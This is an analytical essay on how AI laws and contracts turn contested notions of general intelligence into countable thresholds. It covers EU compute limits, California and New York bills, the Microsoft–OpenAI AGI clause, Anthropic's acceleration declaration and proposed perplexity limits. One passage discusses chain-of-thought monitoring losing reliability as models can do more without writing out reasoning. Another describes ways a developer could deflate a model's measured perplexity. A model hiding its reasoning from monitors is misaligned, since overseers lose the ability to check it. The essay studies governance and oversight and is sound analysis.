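A law or contract that takes effect when AI reaches a certain ability needs a condition that someone can check. Disputes over what general intelligence is have mostly not stalled AI regulation, despite a common claim that they have. Legislators in Europe and the United States have passed rules by replacing the disputed concept with something easier to count, and the best-known delay and the best-known veto had other main causes. However, these substitutes fit the concept less well as AI improves.

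### What governments disagree about

Foreign Policy's *Governments Can't Agree on What AI Actually Is* (2026) attributes the weakness of international AI rules to two disagreements. Most countries say they want to cooperate on AI, but the commitments they make at summits are voluntary and they have done little to enforce them. First, people use "AI" to mean chatbots, future superintelligence or ordinary machine learning, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare to using "vehicle" for every form of transport. Second, people disagree about how much AI will change and how soon. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects a "nontrivial but modest" economic effect over decades, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI to transform nearly every sector quickly.

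Disagreement over how to define AI has not stopped governments from legislating. Governments and international bodies have written at least a hundred legal definitions of AI, across 62 jurisdictions and organisations. This variety is a nuisance for companies that operate in many countries, but each legislature needs only its own definition to pass a law. Countries that share a definition can still regulate differently. The EU based its legal definition of an AI system on that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The United States has also endorsed the OECD's definition, but it has taken a much lighter approach to regulation.

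The second disagreement matters more, but it is about the future, not the meaning of a word. Someone who expects modest effects has reason to oppose strict rules however the law defines AI. Foreign Policy accepts that political interests also play a part, and the contrast between the EU and the United States fits that explanation better than one based on definitions.

### "General-purpose" becomes a number

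The EU's 2024 AI Act comes closest to regulating general intelligence by name. It puts duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models", defined as those that show "significant generality" and competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The legislators didn't specify which tasks, how many, or how well a model must do them, and Google DeepMind's grid of AGI levels has the same gap.

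The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission intends to apply the phrase. The Commission decided that a precise list of tasks and capabilities was not feasible, so it instead uses a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce text or speech, or turn a written description into images or video.

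A rule of thumb shows what that number means. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 operations after about 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^9 parameters × 1.7 × 10^13 tokens ≈ 10^23 operations

The number does not settle every case, because the Commission goes back to the original phrase when the two conflict:

| Model | Training operations | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
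|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a broad range of text | 10^24 | Yes | Probably |
| Text model that does few tasks well | 10^22 | No | No |
| Only transcribes speech | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Only plays chess | 10^24 | No, because it produces no language or images | No |

A company with an unusual model can therefore still argue about whether it is general. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation. But most companies can work out with one multiplication whether the guidelines class their model as general.

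Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that the Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22 and raised it tenfold after a consultation. It did so because the models between the two figures came from universities and research non-profits, which it didn't think the Act should cover. That is a judgment about who should be regulated, and it has little to do with what generality is. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at the higher level and another 126 that might reach it.

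### A standard that moves

The Act puts further duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models".

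The European Commission reads this as a level that it expects to change as capabilities increase. An unchanged model could therefore leave the class once newer models overtake it. Limits on lead in drinking water, by contrast, aren't set relative to other water supplies. A model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after a better model comes out, even if it has left the class.

The definition also doesn't specify how close to the best a model must be, or on which tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects as GPT-6 Astra did. A lawyer could cite that result to argue that Astra doesn't match the most advanced models, or cite Astra's near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games to argue that it does.

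The Act avoids most such arguments by using another number. The July 2026 text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that the model will reach it. A provider can learn this before training starts, since companies plan in advance how much computing they will use.

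A provider can contest the presumption with actual or forecast benchmark results showing that its model isn't among the most advanced. The provider has to supply the evidence, and the duties apply while the Commission considers it. Promising good safety measures won't rebut the presumption, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk rather than proof that there is none.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The criteria include the size of the model and its training data, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page also lists the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A provider may ask the Commission to reconsider after six months. Disputes about capability can therefore arise under the Act only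 when someone challenges the threshold or the Commission considers other criteria.

### Why legislators count operations

The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability. Its main advantage is that providers can estimate it fairly easily and it combines model size and the amount of training data in one figure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) adds that regulators can know it before a model exists, that outsiders can check it, and that a company that cuts its compute to escape the rule will usually get a weaker model. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small firms. A capability test, by contrast, can't be run until the model exists, and its result can depend heavily on the harness.

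The proxy gets worse as developers learn to do more with less. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that trend continued, a capability that first took 10^25 operations would later need much less:

| Years later | Halving every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
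|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^23 | 6.8 × 10^22 |

After three years at the fastest rate, the model would fall below even the 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models. The range is also too wide for legislators to write a reliable schedule of adjustments into the law.

The EU's threshold can exclude capable models and include ordinary ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. The model used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the observation that DeepSeek reached frontier capabilities with less compute, while many other models were probably already above the threshold.

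Training compute also doesn't reflect changes made after training. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply with a different harness and no further training. Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk, because the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly.

Heim and Koessler reply that a compute threshold should only pick out models that deserve a closer look, and that regulators should then use capability tests to decide what the developer has to do. This is a good answer if the second stage works, but it is not clear that it will in the EU. The Commission made a review of the compute threshold one of the year's priorities but moved work on the systemic-risk criteria down the list, according to an internal note summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission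 sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Regulators could instead replace compute with a direct measure of the model, such as its perplexity, which shows how badly it predicts text.

The legislators expected the threshold to need updating and gave the Commission the power to change it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that by July 2025 France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update. The threshold had not changed by July 2026.

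People who want to change the number have to decide what it is for. If it is meant to pick out the most advanced models, as the Act says, it has to rise, because developers now use far more compute than they did in 2023. But it has to fall if it is meant to pick out models above a fixed level of danger, because models need less and less compute to reach that level. This conceptual dispute may be one reason the number hasn't changed, although national interests and companies' wish for predictable rules could explain that just as well.

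### What the EU postponed

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's main rules for "high-risk" systems, a class that the Act defines by use and not by general ability. The class includes systems that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts. The amendment moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

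The European Union said it changed the timetable partly because technical standards and guidance were late and national authorities were slow to be set up, and because keeping to the old dates would have raised costs too much. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed their first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August. They published the first standard only in October 2026, and it covers how a company manages quality rather than what its system can do.

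Disagreement about concepts may have slowed the standards. The Act asks for appropriate accuracy and robustness, and someone has to turn those words into tests. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), who build machine-readable vocabularies for the Act, note in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* that the terms in the standards don't necessarily match those in the law. But a missing national authority has nothing to do with definitions, and there was also political pressure. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. They complained that EU rules were unclear and overlapping, so the lobbying was also partly about vagueness. Nobody can say exactly how much each cause contributed, but disagreement about reasoning or general intelligence was at most a minor one.

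The strongest evidence against the stalling claim is that the EU delayed the part of the Act about job applications and lifts but not the part about general-purpose models, which has the most contested concepts. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the amendment didn't defer the duties on general-purpose models. These had applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on schedule. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

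In one clear case, the amendment did change a rule because a term was vague. Whether an AI system counts as high-risk can depend on whether it is a "safety component" of a product. The European Union concluded that the old definition was too unclear for providers to apply and could cover systems that posed little danger. Under the new approach, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. This would include software that stops a lift door from closing on someone, but not software that shortens the wait for a lift.

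In this case the definition was the main stated cause, and it narrowed the rule without stalling it. The new wording also gives providers some influence over whether the rule applies, since they decide what their system is for and could describe a borderline system as a convenience.

The same amendment shows how quickly legislators can act when they don't need to define an ability. It bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, applies to systems built for the purpose and to systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. Courts will have to decide what counts as "reasonable", as they do in many areas of law, but they won't have to decide whether a system is intelligent.

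### A veto and two laws

American states have used the same kind of number as the EU, set higher:

| Rule | Main trigger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 operations | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training costs | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with more duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
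| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations, plus a revenue test | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

SB 1047, a California bill, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His veto message objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

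The cost of the bill's duties and the opposition to them explain the veto better than these objections to the compute threshold do. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The two bills differ mainly in what they require. SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it does not require audits or a shutdown capability. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed the earlier bill, and Newsom noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

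SB 53 also does not define dangerous capabilities in detail. It describes the harm to be prevented, such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and leaves large developers to set their own thresholds for when a model could cause it. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each failure to follow its own framework. This was a clever way to pass a law while researchers still disagreed about the tests, but it also lets a company choose thresholds its models are unlikely to reach. From 2027, a state agency must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, which should make the compute figure easier to revise.

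New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold based on computing operations and training costs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53, including a test based on revenue. As in California, the negotiations made the law more acceptable to industry, and nobody had to settle what level of intelligence is dangerous.

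### How much evidence to require

Newsom also said he vetoed the bill because it was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. This objection is about how much must be known about a danger before the law may act on it, and legislators can disagree about that even if they agree on every definition.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not impose costly restrictions based on estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but AI has never caused human extinction, and no accepted theory lets anyone calculate the chance that it will. Forecasters' estimates therefore differ enormously.

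Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue the opposite in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They say that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to study, and that companies hold much of the evidence. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s also called for more evidence, which delayed regulation. Casper and colleagues want the first AI laws to make companies produce evidence, for instance by documenting their systems and reporting incidents. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, similarly warn that without well-designed evaluations, governments may have to rely on incomplete or selective information.

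The two sides disagree more about restrictions than about disclosure. An unnecessary reporting rule makes companies do some needless paperwork, but an unnecessary ban may deprive the public of a useful product, and if a necessary ban comes too late, the harm may be permanent. It makes sense to require more evidence for stricter rules, unless the possible harm is so great that waiting for proof is the greater risk. California roughly followed this pattern when it rejected shutdown and audit requirements but accepted disclosure. The incident reports it now collects could give later legislators better evidence for or against stricter rules.

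### The AGI clause

The best example of a rule that did depend on AGI was in a private contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received a licence to its "pre-AGI" technology. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The only public definition of AGI, in OpenAI's charter, was about outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and it was far too vague to determine who held which rights.

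The companies tried to solve this problem with a financial definition. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems that can generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants can understand that figure, but it measures commercial success rather than capability. A system that cured cancer but was given away free would not qualify unless its potential profits counted.

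Even under this definition, the companies could have disagreed for years about whether OpenAI had passed, because accounts differ on whether the condition concerned capability or performance. In the account that Willison quotes, OpenAI's systems only had to be able to generate the profits. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* describes the condition as actually generating them, which was a distant prospect for a company expecting to lose about $5 billion in 2024.

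In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI added a requirement that an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*). This made sense because OpenAI had a financial interest in the outcome, since verification would end its revenue-share payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's exclusive rights. But the announcement didn't specify what definition of AGI the panel would use, and experts can disagree about AGI as easily as anyone else.

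The same agreement made it less important whether AGI had arrived. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 either way, and its rights to OpenAI's research methods would end in 2030 at the latest. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build its own AGI before the declaration, compute thresholds would apply. The companies used dates and counts of computing operations when they wanted terms they could check.

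On 27 April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft removed what was left of the clause. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, and Microsoft described these payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this phrase to mean that the clause no longer applies. *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) gives flexibility and certainty as reasons for the new deal.

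The disputed definition was probably an important cause, since a payment that depends on AGI can't be certain while nobody knows what AGI is. But the new deal also made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider, so both companies had ordinary commercial reasons to renegotiate. The clause is the best support for the view that a contested concept makes a rule unworkable, although the companies did business under it for almost seven years before it became too awkward and they replaced it with dates. Because of that change, none of Microsoft's money was at stake when Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" in September.

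### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's safety policy is a different kind of private rule. It includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, because people could then have too little time to notice and fix problems. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic tried to define this threshold exactly. It would be met if the company observed or projected a year of progress equal to two years at the average pace of 2018 to 2024. Anthropic put that average at roughly a 35-fold increase per year in effective training compute, a measure that counts better methods as well as more computing. Two years of progress at that pace would multiply effective compute by 35 × 35, or about 1,000.

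In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met its current threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies whether the speed-up is observed or only expected. Anthropic said it had relied on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

A rule that can be triggered by a forecast is useful when waiting for proof would be dangerous, as Casper and colleagues argue about laws. A town, for example, orders an evacuation when forecasters expect a flood. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and the company making this one has mixed incentives, because admitting that its models are speeding up research may oblige it to take precautions, while telling investors about fast progress may help it raise money.

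Outsiders have some evidence for judging the claim. Five days before the filing, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on access to the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This differs from the 2024 policy's measure of two years of progress in one, which used a different starting period and counted effective compute instead of success on tasks.

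METR's estimate makes Anthropic's declaration more believable, and METR had also criticised the company's August risk report for understating the acceleration. But the public can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

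## Using one number as a common limit

Anthropic decided for itself that it had met its threshold, but companies that want to slow down together need a measure they all accept, and they have no shared definition of intelligence on which to base one. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that they use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He argues that developers produce intelligence by training a model to predict an enormous amount of text, rather than by building it skill by skill, and that most of their other methods harness that intelligence. If he is right, companies could track intelligence without first agreeing on a definition.

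### What perplexity measures

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. The result is a base model, which developers then train further to follow instructions and solve problems. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One looks up the probability the model gave to "chocolate" after the first three words, does the same for every other token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

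log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and n is the number of tokens. Researchers also call this average the loss. Perplexity itself is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. For a text of four tokens, the calculation might look like this:

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural log |
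|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| **Average** | | **1.151** |

The perplexity is *e* to the power 1.151, or about 3.2. The model's predictions were as uncertain as choices among roughly three equally likely tokens. Lower values are better, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

### OpenAI's scores

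OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the main values with the abilities Pachocki associates with them. The perplexities in the third column follow from the formula.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
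| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.23 | Big advances in computer security and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects transformative abilities |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio could be anywhere from four to ten depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The change in rate matters for planning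 because going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

Whether the new rate will last depends on its cause. The forum user gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) thinks the default explanation should be that OpenAI was catching up. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. This explanation fits the flat stretch before the break. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same loss despite being nearly three years apart. If OpenAI was catching up, the decline should slow once the backlog is used up. However, Pachocki thinks an avalanche of further advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as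 2027. There is less than a year of data from after the break, which is too little to settle the question.

### A limit without a figure

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. None of them would train a model past the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor models had reached a specific milestone. They would then set the next limit.

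One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) warned in September that OpenAI could rely on this method less and less, partly because models with better pretraining are much more capable even when they don't write out their reasoning. This is a stronger argument for a limit on loss than any general link between loss and intelligence, because it connects lower loss to the particular danger that models can do more without writing out reasoning for anyone to check.

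Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and said developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they don't say where it should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to companies that don't.

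The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a comment also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little unfair, since a limit that loosens as safety improves can still hold a company back. But someone other than the company has to decide when to loosen it. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki suggested that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce safety requirements. An auditor paid by the company, however, may be able to do little more than publish its findings, while a government agency could stop a training run.

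Perplexity also doesn't measure a model's ability "relative to people." Programmers don't assign a probability to every possible next token, and doing so would demonstrate a skill that few people need. A loss of 0.70 therefore doesn't translate into being some amount smarter than a person. Altman and Brockman would have to take the comparison with people from other tests and make the usual choices about whom to compare with and under what conditions.

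### Tokens and private code

O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that the score depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so two equally capable models can have very different losses. This is true of loss per token, but dividing the total loss by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text, corrects for it. Suppose one model treats "chocolate" as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.25, while another splits it into "choc" and "olate" and gives each a probability of 0.5. Both give the whole word a probability of 0.25, so both have a total loss of 1.39, the negative log of 0.25. The loss per token is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second, which makes the second seem twice as good. The word takes up nine bytes however a model splits it, so the loss per byte is 0.154 for both.

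The correction can reverse a ranking. Here are two imaginary models that predict the same file of 1,000 bytes:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Total loss | 225 | 220 |
| Loss per byte | 0.225 | 0.220 |

Model A looks better per token, but Model B predicts the file slightly better.

The problem may affect OpenAI's own chart, because GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published scores don't correct for this. If the newer method used 5 per cent fewer tokens for the same code, an equally good model's loss would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. That could make progress in 2024 and 2025 look slower than it was. It wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the method again.

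Measuring loss per byte doesn't make scores comparable when companies use different texts. OpenAI measured its models on private code, which makes it less likely that the models had already seen the answers but prevents outsiders from repeating the test. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Because the two companies used different data, nobody can compare their scores directly.

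The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that scores on code could exaggerate newer models' general progress, because these models train more on code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against this. Ivanov measured the loss of downloadable models on three groups of texts (web pages, code and miscellaneous), all newer than the models' training data. Models that did well on one group tended to do well on the others. However, the agreement was sometimes weaker between the nine datasets that made up the groups, and OpenAI's chart relies on one rather small dataset.

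A neutral organisation could solve much of this by writing or collecting fresh text, keeping it secret, and measuring every company's loss per byte on it. The organisation would need access to the base models, which companies guard closely, and would have to check that nobody had tampered with them, because a company can easily make a model look worse. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on such text is infinite.

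A developer could also use a subtler trick, multiplying all of a model's probabilities by 0.9 and spreading the remaining 10 per cent thinly over nonsense tokens. The model would still prefer the same answers, but its loss would rise by 0.105, from 0.76 to about 0.87. That increase would appear to erase most of the progress since GPT-4. Inspectors would therefore have to examine how a company trained and ran the model, as well as its score.

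### One score from many benchmarks

Epoch AI instead gets a single number by combining benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so models from 2023 and 2026 have few useful tests in common. The index began with nearly 40 benchmarks, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

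score = S(slope × (ability − difficulty))

S is the S-shaped logistic curve that METR also uses for its time horizons. The slope measures how sharply a benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. Nobody can observe ability or difficulty, so a computer looks for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. As in the latent factor model, one hidden ability accounts for results on many tests.

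Suppose that two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and that an older model scores 88 per cent on the easy one and 27 per cent on the hard one. On the logistic curve, these scores put the model's ability two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the hard benchmark's, so the hard benchmark is three units more difficult. A newer model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73 per cent, which puts its ability one unit above that benchmark's difficulty and two units above the older model's ability. The newer model is therefore four units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and should score about 98 per cent on it.

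Epoch AI converts these units to a scale on which OpenAI's o1-mini scores about 137 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro about 154. It calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for non-reasoning models.

Unlike perplexity, the index reflects what a model learns after pretraining. Outsiders can calculate it for any model they can test, but only after a company has finished the model. Loss, by contrast, falls gradually during pretraining, so a company that tracked it could stop before reaching a limit.

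The result also depends on which benchmarks the index includes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examined whether four measures of progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. One measure, based on a set of programming tasks called WeirdML, did not. Models get five attempts at submitting working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't focused their recent training on such conditions. A company that wanted to stay under a limit on the index could neglect the benchmarks included in it.

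### Abilities gained after pretraining

Perplexity misses most of the effect of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. According to Techkoll, Kaplan concludes that loss misses much of what makes models capable. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. This is presumably one reason his limits would include other measurements.

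The two numbers also give different dates for when AI progress accelerated. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration in the best index score to April 2024, in the middle of the period when OpenAI's loss hardly moved. In 2026 loss began to fall much faster, but METR found no matching break in the Epoch index or in a similar index of its own. In a note on 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens. Improvements in that skill would raise benchmark scores without changing the loss. METR describes such notes as unfinished research, and this explanation is still a hypothesis.

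A regulator relying only on loss would have concluded that OpenAI made almost no progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although reasoning models arrived in that period. The index alone would have shown no sign of the change in pretraining that preceded OpenAI's recent mathematical results.

Ivanov estimated how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress if other training continued. He used 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each model's index score from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so a limit on loss would still allow about 52 per cent of the progress (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent).

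Halving the rate of progress might be worth doing, but it falls far short of capping how capable AI can become. The estimate may also be too optimistic, because the companies in Ivanov's data were free to improve their pretraining, and under a limit they would move money and researchers to reinforcement learning. Lorica writes that Anthropic raised this concern too and added that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods, then make a sudden jump when the limit loosened.

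Defenders of perplexity can reply that no single measure is enough, and that perplexity captures progress that a compute threshold misses. A METR employee, speaking personally and quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, considers it much better than a compute threshold because much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently. Better pretraining methods lower perplexity even when the amount of compute stays the same. Cotra, also at METR, calls perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on. These are good reasons to include perplexity in an agreement, along with at least one measure of the finished model.

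### How much a step is worth

Equal drops in loss don't necessarily bring equal gains in ability. The drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 brought useful step-by-step reasoning. A drop half that size, from 0.80 to 0.76, came with solutions to long-standing mathematical problems. AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki says he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and that perhaps nobody is testing for it today.

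Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows how low loss can go. Some of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer happens to choose for a variable, so even an ideal model would have a loss above zero. What a step means depends on how close it comes to that floor:

| Fall in loss | Share of avoidable loss removed if the floor is 0.20 | If the floor is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.91 | 10% | 21% |
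| 0.76 to 0.68 | 14% | 50% |

With a floor of 0.20, the two falls are fairly similar. With a floor of 0.60, the later fall removes half of the remaining avoidable error. METR's finding that loss is falling seven times faster therefore doesn't mean that models are getting smarter seven times faster.

The Epoch index has the same problem in another form. Its zero point and the size of its points are conventions, as with degrees Celsius, so a model that scores 150 isn't 50 per cent more capable than one that scores 100. Unlike temperature differences, which have a physical meaning, the distances between index scores depend on the assumed curve. Suppose a model improves from 50 to 90 per cent on a benchmark, and its successor reaches 99 per cent. On the logistic curve, the second improvement is 9 per cent larger than the first. On the curve of the normal distribution, another S-shaped curve that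 statisticians often use for tests, it is 18 per cent smaller. It may be impossible to tell from the scores alone which curve is right, so they can't always show whether progress sped up or slowed down.

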